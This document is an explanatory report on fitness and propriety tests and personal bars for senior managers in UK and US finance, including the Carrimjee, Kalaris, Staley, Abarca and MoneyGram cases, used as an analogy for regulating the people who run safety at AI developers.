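# Fitness and propriety standards for people who run AI safety functions

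## What a fitness and propriety test is

A fitness and propriety test, or fit and proper test, is a judgement on whether a named person has the competence (fitness) and integrity (propriety) to hold a regulated post. Regulators in finance, health care and nuclear power make these judgements, and they can follow an adverse one with a bar, which is an order that stops the person from holding some or all posts in an industry, for a time or indefinitely. It is an open question whether the people who run safety at AI developers should face anything similar. For example, a regulator might find that a developer misreported the result of a test for dangerous capabilities in its model, and the person who signed the report might then leave and be hired to run safety at a rival. No frontier AI law so far appears to let a regulator block such an appointment.

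The signatory in this example is a safety lead, the senior person at an AI developer responsible for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, whatever their job title. The role is a control function because the safety lead checks the business, as heads of compliance, risk and audit do in other industries. Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from those models. The people a developer names as responsible for carrying out its framework are its designated senior personnel, and they might not include the safety lead.

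### Competence and integrity

UK finance has a detailed written version of the test. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, must approve people before they take certain senior posts. In the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), the most important considerations are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Financial soundness concerns unpaid court debts and bankruptcy, and having modest means does not count against a candidate. The list of relevant evidence is long and deliberately not exhaustive. It includes whether an employer has dismissed the candidate or asked them to resign, whether a regulator has disciplined any business they were involved in, and whether they have been truthful with regulators. The FCA assesses candidates for a particular job, including whether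 they have enough time to do it.

A person can meet the standard for fitness but not for propriety, or the reverse. Tariq Carrimjee founded a small London asset manager and was its senior partner and compliance officer. In April 2010 one of his clients may have been trying to manipulate the closing price of Gazprom securities, and Carrimjee did not raise the alarm. The FCA accused him of turning a blind eye, which is a charge against his integrity, and decided to ban him from the whole industry. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to FCA decisions, rejected the integrity charge in 2015 but found that he should have seen the risk and had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. The FCA then barred him only from compliance and money-laundering reporting posts, and the Tribunal let that narrower bar stand in *Carrimjee v FCA* (2016).

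His lawyers argued that this was a single mistake, more than six years old, and that the circumstances were very specific because he had relied on a family friend who knew the markets well. The panel rejected this argument because compliance officers exist to deal with rare and unusual circumstances. He had taken a rigorous three-day course shortly before the hearing, but this did not persuade the panel either. He gave vague answers about how he would apply the training, and the panel observed that it is "relatively easy" to learn not to repeat one's last mistake. The same reasoning would readily apply to a safety lead, whose most serious decisions may concern model behaviour that nobody has seen before.

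Thomas Kalaris, by contrast, was refused approval because of dishonesty rather than lack of ability. He had four decades of experience in finance and had run Barclays' wealth business before he founded his own firm, Saranac Partners, in 2015. Saranac asked the FCA in 2020 to approve him as its chief executive, and the FCA refused in 2022. In *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), the Upper Tribunal found that he had given dishonest answers in two interviews with the regulator, in 2013 and 2014. In the later interview he claimed that he first learned of a critical consultancy report in December 2012, although he already knew of it before then. The FCA did not allege that he had acted improperly in the events under investigation, but his answers about them were enough to justify the refusal. The tribunal added that dishonesty in just one of the interviews would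 have led to the same outcome.

The signatory in the AI example could resemble either of these men, depending on what the signatory knew when signing. If they didn't realise that the testers had barely tried to draw out the dangerous behaviour, the problem is competence, which experience might fix. If they knew the true result and reported a different one, the problem is dishonesty, and more training would not fix it.

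### Fines, convictions, licences and dismissals

A fine deals with past misconduct, while a bar is meant to reduce the risk of more. Carrimjee received a penalty of £89,004 and the order keeping him out of compliance work. He argued that the order was unlawful because the FCA had partly justified it as a message to the industry. The Upper Tribunal accepted that a regulator may not use a bar as extra punishment, but it saw nothing improper in the FCA pointing out that a published bar will deter other people. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same conduct usually supports both measures and the person who receives them may well experience both as punishment.

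A fitness test also differs from a criminal trial. The FCA does not automatically reject an applicant who has a conviction; it considers the seriousness of the offence, its relevance to the proposed role, how long ago it happened and whether the person has reformed. An acquittal does not settle fitness either. Professional Adviser's *Why acquitted ex-Barclays Wealth boss still faced FCA CEO ban* recounts that Kalaris was acquitted of fraud in 2020, the same year that Saranac applied for his approval. Some regimes use statutory disqualification, which automatically excludes a person after a listed event, such as a conviction, unless the regulator grants an exception.

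A professional licence, such as a doctor's, qualifies its holder to practise an occupation. FCA approval is narrower because it covers a particular function at a particular firm. For example, Kalaris's long career at Barclays did not entitle him to run Saranac.

A dismissed employee is free to work for another employer. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, wrote in a 2018 toolkit on misconduct that "employees are mobile, but their conduct records are not". Former employers often withhold these records because they fear defamation or privacy claims. Starling Insights' *UK FCA Expands Non-Financial Misconduct Rules* (2025) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would extend its rules on bullying, harassment and similar misconduct to around 37,000 more firms from September 2026, and would require firms to disclose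 serious, substantiated cases in references. The finance careers site eFinancialCareers describes a broader requirement that also covers suspected misconduct, so that people cannot avoid disclosure by resigning when an investigation starts. But a reference does not stop an employer that knows the history from hiring the person anyway, and the rival developer in the example is quite possibly such an employer.

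### Before appointment and after a finding

The timing of the test changes who has to persuade whom. Where a post needs prior approval, UK law lets the FCA approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper. As the Upper Tribunal confirmed in Kalaris's case, the FCA has only to show that it is "not satisfied", rather than prove that the candidate is unfit, and a serious unresolved doubt counts against the applicant. The hiring firm has to assess the candidate first, but its opinion carries limited weight. Saranac concluded that its founder was fit and that his conduct in the interviews did not count against him, but the panel disregarded that view of the interviews and made its own findings.

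A regulator that wants to exclude someone after a finding usually has to prove its case. In Carrimjee's second hearing, both sides accepted that the FCA had the burden of proof. In such cases the tribunal establishes the facts and then considers whether a reasonable regulator could have made the decision. If not, it sends the matter back. It does not decide for itself whether the person is fit.

A regulator can fail to meet that burden. According to the court's account in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Thomas Seiler & Anor*, the FCA decided to ban three executives of the Julius Baer banking group for recklessness and lack of integrity. The Upper Tribunal unanimously rejected the case. Global Relay, a compliance technology company, reports that the panel found mostly errors of judgement and weaknesses in competence, and concluded that a ban for lack of integrity would be irrational. Whether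 the regulator carries the burden could decide the outcome in the AI example. If approval were required, the signatory would have to explain the misreported test before starting work at the rival. Otherwise, a regulator would have to build a case against them, probably while they were already in the job.

### What varies from case to case

The trigger is the event that starts the process. Often it is an enforcement finding, a formal conclusion by a regulator, tribunal or court that a firm or a person broke a rule. The finding need not come from the regulator that imposes the bar. In *Allen v FCA* (2014), an Upper Tribunal case, it came from the High Court, which had found in civil litigation that Stephen Allen knowingly gave false evidence. Allen had also given the regulator a partial, redacted copy of that judgment to discredit someone else, with its criticism of him hidden. A finding against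 a firm is weaker evidence about any one employee. The FCA would take it into account, but the misreported test in the example would not by itself show that the signatory was at fault.

Personal fault usually depends on whether someone took reasonable steps, meaning those a competent person in the post would have taken to prevent the breach. The regulator may have to prove that the person fell short, as it did in Carrimjee's case, or the person may have to prove that they did not. A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden to the individual, because once the triggering facts are shown, the law treats a further fact as true unless the affected person proves otherwise.

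Bars also differ in scope and length. The FCA can prohibit someone from one function, a class of functions or all of them. Carrimjee's bar was function-specific, meaning it covered only certain posts, so he could still seek approval as chief executive of a new firm with somebody else as compliance officer. Breaking a prohibition order is a criminal offence, and regulated firms must take reasonable care not to give a barred person the prohibited work. Carrimjee's order had no end date, but he could apply to have it lifted once he had gained the necessary experience. Getting a bar lifted can take years. The Upper Tribunal's *Jonathan Milroy Townrow* (2013) concerned a man whom an earlier tribunal had found unfit for lack of integrity in January 2006. The regulator was still refusing to lift his bar in January 2012.

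The last variable is whether the bar is published. If it isn't, only the regulator and the firms it contacts will know about it. The FCA (2024) named Kalaris in a public notice that summarised the findings of dishonesty and directed readers to the full judgment. Anyone who wants to keep such a notice private must overcome a strong presumption in favour of publication. In the Upper Tribunal's *Kasim Garipoglu & Anor v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the judge required cogent evidence that publication would do disproportionate harm, and did not find it. Garipoglu, who owned financial firms in several countries, did not contest the finding that he was unfit. He challenged the bar itself on the grounds that its purpose was preventive and he no longer posed a risk, since he had withdrawn from UK finance and offered binding commitments to stay out. A safety lead who had moved abroad or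 left the field could make the same argument.

### The case for personal bars and the worry about them

When a regulator fines a company, the cost falls on its shareholders, while the people who made the decisions may keep their jobs or take their habits to a new employer. The FSB warned that firms can come to see fines as a cost of doing business, and that a valuable deterrent is lost when misconduct poses no risk to a person's future employment. Company-level penalties also give executives a reason not to look for misconduct. *Five questions answered* (New Statesman, 2013) reported that a UK parliamentary commission on banking had found that senior executives "promptly donned the blindfolds" because ignorance of wrongdoing kept them safe from any penalty. The commission proposed assigning the most important responsibilities in a bank to specific senior people, who would then have to answer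 for them (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*). A bar helps enforce that assignment and, unlike a fine on the old employer, affects the person's next appointment.

The person blamed for a failure may not have had the power to prevent it. Carrimjee's case was easy in this respect because he ran both the firm and its compliance function, and nobody could overrule him. A safety lead might sign a report on tests that another team designed, to a deadline that the chief executive set, without the authority to delay the model's release. The FSB cautioned that the problem may lie with the organisation rather than the individuals in it, and that organisations find it easier to blame an individual than to examine their own incentives and controls. It also warned that a single failing could unjustly stigmatise someone. Carrimjee fought his bar because of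 that stigma, although he did not want to do compliance work again. Clear written responsibilities offer some protection, since employees can use them to show that their actions were reasonable given the tasks they had. They protect a safety lead only if that person still has the authority described on paper when a release date is approaching.

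## UK finance: approving, fining and barring senior managers

Most of the UK's current rules on who may run a financial firm date from the aftermath of the 2007–08 financial crisis. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began on 7 March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and certain large investment firms, and later spread across financial services. It replaced the Approved Persons Regime, under which managers could define their own roles, and, according to Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond*, personal liability depended on showing that they had caused the problem. This is hard to show when many people contributed to a decision, so the new regime makes firms settle in advance who is responsible for what. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks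 and insurers, run the regime jointly.

### From application to reference

Under section 60A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm must satisfy itself that a candidate is fit and proper before it applies for approval, which includes contacting former employers and checking for criminal convictions where it can. The regulator then has three months to decide under section 61, although the FCA and PRA already report their performance against a two-month target. The senior management functions that need approval include compliance oversight and money-laundering reporting, and a residual category covers executives who run an important area that has no function of its own.

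Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, which records what they are accountable for. The regulators' rules list "prescribed responsibilities" that each firm must allocate to its senior managers, so firms can't leave gaps. The Bank of England explains that one of these is the firm's compliance with the rules on outsourcing. Firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together.

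A larger group of staff below the senior managers have jobs that could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulator, must certify under section 63F that each of them is fit and proper, and must repeat the assessment every year. Most employees, certified or not, must follow a short set of conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. Senior managers have additional rules, two of which matter in the cases below. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, and they must disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

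When someone changes jobs, the old employer has to supply a regulatory reference. Since April 2026, the deadline has been four weeks, down from six.

The three tests of honesty, competence and financial soundness apply at each of these stages, and the FCA expects firms to use substantially the same criteria as it does. Under honesty, integrity and reputation, both consider adverse judgments and settlements in civil cases, interviews during an investigation, justified complaints, disqualification as a company director, and a management role at a business that became insolvent while the person was there or within a year afterwards. These events count whether they happened in the UK or abroad. None is decisive, and the assessor has to weigh the relevance and importance of each. A firm reassessing someone's competence should work from an up-to-date description of what that person does. A dismissal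 for drug or alcohol abuse counts against competence only if it bears on the person's continuing ability to do the work.

### The powers in the Act

A regulator can withdraw a senior manager's approval under section 63 if it considers the manager no longer fit and proper. A firm that believes there are grounds for withdrawal has to tell the regulator. Withdrawal ends the person's authority to do one job at one firm. A prohibition order under section 56 goes further because it also applies at other employers, and the regulator can impose one on somebody who holds no approval.

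Regulators can fine senior managers for misconduct under section 66. A senior manager can commit misconduct by breaking a conduct rule or by failing in the "duty of responsibility" in section 66A (section 66B is the PRA's equivalent). To establish a failure in this duty, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the person was a senior manager at the time, that they were responsible for managing the activity in question, and that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the firm's breach or stop it continuing. The regulator does not have to find the person unfit to fine them, and it can impose a fine under section 66 or a bar under section 56 without imposing the other.

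### The presumption that Parliament repealed

Parliament originally wanted senior managers to prove the last of those four points. The parliamentary commission recommended reversing the burden of proof, and in 2013 Parliament enacted a rebuttable "presumption of responsibility". If a bank broke a rule in a senior manager's area of responsibility, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

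There was a good argument for putting the burden of proof on managers. They usually know better than the regulator what they asked, read and decided, and a manager who had deliberately avoided learning about a problem would have had no defence. The objection was that this presumed managers guilty. *Bankers no longer guilty until proved innocent*, a commentary by the compliance consultancy Comsure, makes that objection in its title and also says that the regulators had singled out banks for treatment that no other sector received.

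In a policy paper of 15 October 2015 on extending the regime to all financial firms, the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption. Parliament repealed it in 2016, before it took effect, and replaced it with the duty of responsibility. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

Bailey was right in the sense that the standard of reasonable steps survived, but the burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is thin. A manager who says they raised the alarm at a meeting where nobody took minutes would have lost under the presumption, whereas under the duty the regulator may well lose. Lawyers still advise senior managers to behave as if they might have to prove their own case. *SM&CR 2.0* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), recommends keeping a record of challenges, escalations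 and decisions taken under pressure as they happen.

### Steven Smith: a fine and a bar from compliance work

Steven Smith became both the compliance officer and the money-laundering reporting officer of Sonali Bank (UK) in February 2011. The bank was small, with six branches and a turnover of about £10 million, and served the Bangladeshi community in the UK. The regulator had found serious weaknesses in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls the year before, and nine of the 19 items in its repair plan were still outstanding when Smith took over. An outside reviewer found "systemic" failings in July 2014.

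The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) accepts that Smith was overstretched. He was also the data protection officer, managed and trained his own staff, and took the minutes at board and audit committee meetings, which could last a full day. His department completed only 17 of the 75 reviews of trade finance files that the bank's procedures required. He had no time to visit the branches. The bank didn't buy a crime information service, although he recommended it three years running, and took years to install the software improvements he asked for.

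The FCA's case was mainly about what he told his superiors. In his annual reports for 2011 and 2012, he confirmed that his department had appropriate resources. When internal auditors found deficiencies in 83% of the trade finance files they sampled, he told the board that the problem was the number and frequency of the bank's checks, and didn't mention the state of the files. Year after year he called the small number of suspicious activity reports from staff "surprising", but he never investigated the reason. When a board member asked about it in January 2013, he said he was content that branch staff understood their duties. A later review of the bank's files led to 243 more reports.

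Smith also made mistakes that a larger team might not have prevented. The bank had two systems for sending money abroad, and for more than three years he assumed that his daily monitoring reports covered both, when they covered only one. When he reviewed trade finance transactions, he let the business unit choose the files.

The FCA said that a reporting officer without management's support can still report concerns firmly to senior management and keep a record, escalate to the board or its committees, alert the auditors, ask for independent expert advice, set out the problem fully in their annual report, or go to the FCA in confidence. Smith took none of these steps. The list is a useful guide to what reasonable steps might mean for someone who lacks the authority to fix a problem, since each step involves telling somebody about it.

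The FCA fined him £17,900. It started from a percentage of his income, reduced the result because it was disproportionate, added 10% because he had known about the earlier warnings, and took off 30% because he settled early. It also found a "serious lack of competence and capability" and barred him from compliance and money-laundering reporting posts at any regulated firm. He could still do other work in finance. All his conduct predated the 2016 regime, so the FCA judged it by the old standards for approved persons, but it wrote the bar to cover the equivalent posts under the new regime.

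Smith's chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, was not fined. The FCA considered that Prodhan, who had controlled the budget, had failed to oversee and adequately resource Smith's department, and had contributed to a culture in which staff did not take the rules seriously. It thought a fine appropriate for him too, but he contested the case and might not have been able to travel to the UK for a hearing. The FCA issued a public censure instead, because it considered that lengthy litigation over a fine he was unlikely to pay would be neither practical nor fair.

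### Carlos Abarca: a fine and no bar

Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and wanted to move to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company. Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the move, and for the relationship with SABIS.

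TSB switched IT systems over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with technology in the branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) concentrates on how Abarca satisfied himself that SABIS was ready. On 5 April, a little over two weeks before the switch, SABIS wrote that it was confident in the platform. Some tests were still unfinished. The letter also referred to assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, which came with caveats and were partly statements of what the suppliers expected to do. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined these assurances critically. He then signed an attestation as part of the paper recommending that TSB go ahead. A single paragraph of the attestation stated that SABIS was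 ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation was reliable. He did not attach the letter, and the board never received it.

Several smaller services had already moved to the new platform and run into problems, but he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards. In his favour, he had played a key part in postponing the main move from its original date in November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the platform was ready.

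The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with outsourcing rules, and that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It set the fine at 15% of his income of about £777,000 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not bar him. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly, and it noted that he had no previous breaches. TSB paid the PRA £18.9 million.

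The safety lead in the AI example could easily be in this position. Developers often depend on outside testers, and someone who signs a release recommendation based on a tester's letter has to decide how far to question it. By the standard applied to Abarca, a reputable tester and a suitable contract would not be enough.

### Jes Staley: barred over a letter

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. On 8 October 2019 the bank sent the FCA a letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In the letter, which Staley had approved, Barclays said that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank.

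Hundreds of emails later showed otherwise. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) reports that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and had been in contact with him in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015. The two also had indirect contact in 2016 and 2017. In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and bar him from senior management and other influential positions in the industry. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which heard it over 14 days, according to Outer Temple Chambers.

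Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) reports that the Tribunal found the two statements inaccurate and relevant to whether Staley was fit for his job. It found that he knew they were inaccurate, was aware that they might mislead the FCA, and acted unreasonably in taking that risk. Such recklessness is enough to show a lack of integrity, so the FCA did not have to prove that he intended to deceive it. The Tribunal also found that he had a clear motive for playing down the friendship, that some of his evidence lacked credibility and that he had shown no remorse.

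As in Kalaris's case, the problem was the account Staley gave to the regulator. The FCA didn't bar him for having known Epstein. The judge remarked that Staley had faced a "difficult dilemma", since telling Barclays the truth would probably have led to an investigation and put his career at risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found this odd, because it was unclear what the FCA would have investigated if he had admitted to the friendship. If the firm is right, Staley might have kept his career by disclosing it.

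The Tribunal set Staley's fine itself, cutting it to £1,107,306.92 because Barclays had meanwhile refused to let him receive deferred shares. On the bar, it decided only whether the order was reasonably open to the FCA, and held that it was. It considered his breaches a serious failure of judgement that, given Barclays' importance, could have damaged confidence in the financial system. Staley did not appeal, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) brought the bar into force on 23 July 2025. *Staley v FCA* (2025), by 4 Stone Buildings, a barristers' chambers that acted for the regulator, describes the case as the FCA's first attempt to bar a current or former chief executive of one of the UK's four biggest banks.

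A judge has already cited the Staley decision on the importance of candour in a case about costs, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case*. She was explaining why she would not have awarded costs to a firm whose director had repeatedly told the FCA something untrue.

### Why the outcomes differ

The amount of harm does not explain who was barred. Abarca's failings contributed to months of disruption for nearly two million people, but he was not barred from taking another senior job. The FCA's published account does not show that anyone lost money because of Staley's letter, yet he received the widest bar of the three.

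The regulator's conclusion about the person explains more. The FCA found that Staley lacked integrity, and because a senior manager in any post has to be truthful with regulators, the bar covered all such posts. Smith lacked competence in compliance work, and his bar covered only that work, as did Carrimjee's. Abarca's failing was also one of competence in a broad sense, but the PRA described it as errors of judgement in supervising one supplier and did not say that he was unfit to be a chief information officer. Smith, by contrast, had failed at most parts of his job and had reassured the board while doing so.

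This explanation has limits. Abarca's breaches lasted two years, so they were hardly an isolated slip, and the PRA gave no reasons for not seeking a bar. He and Smith both settled, so no tribunal tested the reasoning in either notice, and people who settle may accept findings they could have defeated in court. The cases also involved two different regulators. They are therefore weak evidence that technology chiefs are generally less likely to be barred than compliance officers.

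When somebody does contest a bar, a tribunal can send the decision back to the FCA. In a case that Osborne Clarke describes, the FCA imposed a partial bar, but the Tribunal reached "significantly different" findings on the facts and was not satisfied that the order was still within the range of reasonable decisions. It told the FCA to reconsider, and pointed to the time that had passed and the man's otherwise spotless record.

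### Should compliance chiefs be personally liable?

Mark Taylor, who used to run financial crime compliance at Goldman Sachs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, thinks people in Smith's position should face no personal liability under the regime. Comsure's *End Personal Liability for Compliance Chiefs and MLROs* (2026) summarises his interview with The Banker. He argues that difficult compliance decisions arise because the business wants to do something risky, so the chief executive and the business managers should bear the consequences. He considers it unrealistic to hold one reporting officer at a very large bank responsible for everything under the role, and says the threat of liability makes decision-making "brittle". At smaller firms, he adds, a salary of £90,000 is not enough for the risk. He concedes that the regime focuses the mind.

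The law firm WilmerHale's *Compliance officer liability between a rock and a hard place* (2017) pointed out that, by the FCA's account, every compliance officer the FCA had punished had completely failed to act with the appropriate care and skill. On this view, a competent officer who is overruled has little reason to fear punishment. Smith's case supports this, because he could easily have written in an annual report that his department could not do its work, but he wrote the opposite.

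But speaking up can be riskier for compliance officers than the FCA's list of steps suggests. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considered what a compliance officer should do if senior managers ignore their concerns or, worse, tell them to give the regulator false information. The officer may have to choose between reporting their employers and resigning. Moving all the liability to the chief executive would spare compliance officers this choice, but it would also remove a reason for them to tell the chief executive, the board or the regulator what they know. It seems better to hold compliance officers liable for what they report and fail to report, and to hold the people who control budgets and deadlines liable for the rest. The outcome at Sonali shows how hard it can be to hold those people liable.

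### Evidence on whether the regime works

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, largely by surveying firms and senior managers, and most respondents said behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence because they were describing themselves to their own regulator.

A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq reports no cases under the duty of responsibility in the ten years since the regime began, and no noticeable rise in the number of individuals facing enforcement action. The PRA brought its case against Abarca under the conduct rule on reasonable steps, which overlaps substantially with that duty. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* described his fine as the first the firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. The FCA and PRA had in fact fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, but two such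 fines in seven years would still be very few.

A low count could mean that clear responsibilities have made managers more careful, or that regulators find these cases too hard to prove, and the figures don't show which. Bars tend to involve dishonesty or a lack of candour, which often leave a paper trail. According to its list of fines for 2025, the FCA fined Jean-Noel Alba £1,049,500 and barred him in the same week as Staley's case, also for a lack of integrity and a failure to be open with the regulator. More cases may follow, as BCLP reads the regulator's recent enforcement bulletin to mean that investigations into senior managers make up a substantial share of the FCA's current work.

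The Treasury received 58 responses to its 2025 consultation on reform, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a significant majority wanted to take certification out of the Act, and several respondents said that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said that certification reinforces accountability among people below the top level, and worried that standards would diverge without it, especially at smaller firms. Fewer complained about the principle of holding senior managers responsible, although several firms said that it deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Any damage to London has been modest so far, since it still ranks second only to New York in an index of global financial centres, according to the Mondaq commentary.

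### The 2026 reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. The first phase needed no new legislation. The FCA set out its part in *PS26/6*, published on 22 April 2026, and most of the changes took effect two days later.

When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can fill the post without approval for up to 12 weeks. Firms used to need the regulator's decision within that time, but now they only have to apply within it, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Firms also have up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities, and no longer need new criminal record checks for people who move within the same group.

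Some of the changes tighten the rules. The FCA's new guidance makes explicit that senior managers must disclose relevant matters about themselves, such as a prosecution for fraud, as well as about their firms. Further guidance, in force since 1 September, requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that colleagues promptly escalate anything the regulator should know about.

The second phase depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the Lords in May 2026, according to the commentary on Mondaq. The government intends to remove the annual certification requirement from the Act and let the regulators write a more flexible version into their own rules. The detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities would also move from the Act to the regulators' rules. Firms could apply for time-limited or conditional approval. Regulators can already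 impose such limits but rarely do, because the required formal notices can stigmatise the person concerned.

The most important proposal would let firms fill some senior posts without the regulator's prior approval. The firm would assess the candidate itself and then notify the regulator. Most respondents supported this, saying that it would speed up hiring and let regulators concentrate on the most critical posts. A minority feared that firms would appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from a parent company, with no objective check. The government replied that these appointees would have the same duties as other senior managers, and that regulators could still intervene afterwards or require prior approval at particular firms.

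Intervening after a manager has started is harder, however, because the burden of proof would probably move to the regulator. Under a notification system, Kalaris could have started work at Saranac while the FCA was still assembling its evidence. Posts as senior as his may well still need approval. For other posts, BCLP expects regulators to rely more on supervision and enforcement once they vet less at the outset, which could leave individual managers more exposed than they are now.

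## MoneyGram's compliance chief: when failing at the job leads to a bar

Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a US money transfer company with outlets around the world, from 2003 until May 2008. Years after he left, the US Treasury sued to bar him from the financial industry. It accused him of failing in his duties as compliance chief, not of taking part in the frauds that passed through the company. The UK bar on Steven Smith also followed from failures in compliance work, but Haider had far more power to fix what was wrong.

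### Forty-nine outlets in Canada

Criminals used MoneyGram to collect money from people they had deceived, many of them elderly. In one common scheme, they told victims they had won a lottery but had to pay taxes or fees before receiving the prize. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that combats money laundering, said MoneyGram's Fraud Department collected thousands of complaints from victims.

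Haider later admitted much of what happened inside the company, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, a 2017 press release from the federal prosecutors in New York. He admitted that he oversaw both the Fraud Department and the anti-money-laundering department. He also admitted that he could adopt a policy for disciplining or cutting off outlets, and that he had the final say on cutting off any particular outlet over fraud.

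In 2006 and 2007 the Fraud Department proposed such a policy for outlets with a high risk of fraud. Haider had a draft by March 2007, but the Sales Department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt the policy while he was there. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the company's outside lawyers had told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that MoneyGram planned to adopt it.

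In April 2007 the Fraud Department recommended cutting off some outlets in Canada. Its director gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh ran four of the outlets. Customers had filed 150 fraud reports about those four, with losses of more than $300,000, and Ugoh later admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud. The Sales Department resisted again, and Haider left the vast majority of the 49 outlets open.

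He had also organised the work so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government did not generally see the Fraud Department's figures. MoneyGram filed no reports on many of the outlets that his staff had identified as problems, and it let some of their operators open more outlets.

### The penalty and the 2016 ruling

The government dealt with the company first. In November 2012 MoneyGram signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid a criminal trial if it meets certain conditions. MoneyGram forfeited $100 million, accepted an independent monitor and admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme. It also admitted aiding and abetting wire fraud, according to *FinCEN Fines and Seeks to Bar Former MoneyGram Executive from Financial Industry*.

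Two years later, FinCEN concluded that Haider had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that requires financial firms to try to prevent money laundering, and set a penalty of $1 million (*In the Matter of Thomas E. Haider*, 2014). The same day, the government asked a federal court to enforce the penalty and to bar him from taking part in the affairs of any financial institution for a period of years.

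Haider's penalty could have been much larger. The Act allowed $25,000 for each day without an effective programme. Because of a time limit, FinCEN counted only his last 190 days at the company, which came to $4.75 million. FinCEN also alleged more than 40 failures to report suspicious activity, each of which could add $25,000. The April 2007 spreadsheets predated those 190 days, so they presumably mattered as evidence of what he already knew.

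Haider asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that only the company could be liable for a bad programme. The Act requires "each financial institution" to have an anti-money-laundering programme, whereas a neighbouring provision on reporting suspicious transactions expressly mentions directors, officers and employees. Judge David Doty rejected this reading in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016). The Act's general penalty clause covers any partner, director, officer or employee who wilfully violates almost any part of the Act, including the programme requirement.

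Haider argued that the government's request for a bar came too late because punishments have a five-year time limit. The government replied that the bar was meant to protect the public and so had no time limit. Doty held that he needed more facts to decide whether the government could obtain the bar, including how likely Haider was to repeat the misconduct and what other consequences the bar would have for him. Doty rejected Haider's argument that FinCEN had denied him a fair process, because FinCEN could not collect the money or impose the bar without going to court, where Haider could demand the government's evidence and have a full trial.

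### What Haider admitted

The case never went to trial. In May 2017 Doty approved a settlement in which Haider agreed to pay $250,000 and accepted a court order barring him for three years from performing a compliance function for any money transmitter operating in the United States. He accepted responsibility for leaving open outlets that were probably complicit in fraud, for failing to adopt the discipline policy, and for keeping the fraud data from the analysts who needed it. The penalty clause required a wilful violation of the Act. Haider did not admit to one, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017).

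Haider defended himself publicly on the day of the announcement. Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017) quotes him as saying that the sales division had rejected the Fraud Department's proposals. He added that state regulators had audited the programme more than three dozen times and that they and outside consultants had found it satisfactory. His statement about Sales is consistent with his admissions, but it is a weak defence for someone who had the final say. The audits could have helped him more, and a trial might have established whether the auditors ever saw the figures on the 49 outlets.

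The settlement is good evidence that Haider did the job badly. He had the information and the authority to act, as he admitted, and people lost money at outlets he could have closed. It is much weaker evidence that he was unfit for similar work in 2017. Nobody established how likely he was to repeat the misconduct, which Doty had said he would need to consider. The terms of the bar also look more like the result of bargaining than a judgement on fitness. It began nine years after he left MoneyGram and still allowed him to run compliance at a bank, where he would have faced many of the same risks. Under an approval system like the UK's, the unanswered questions might have counted against him.

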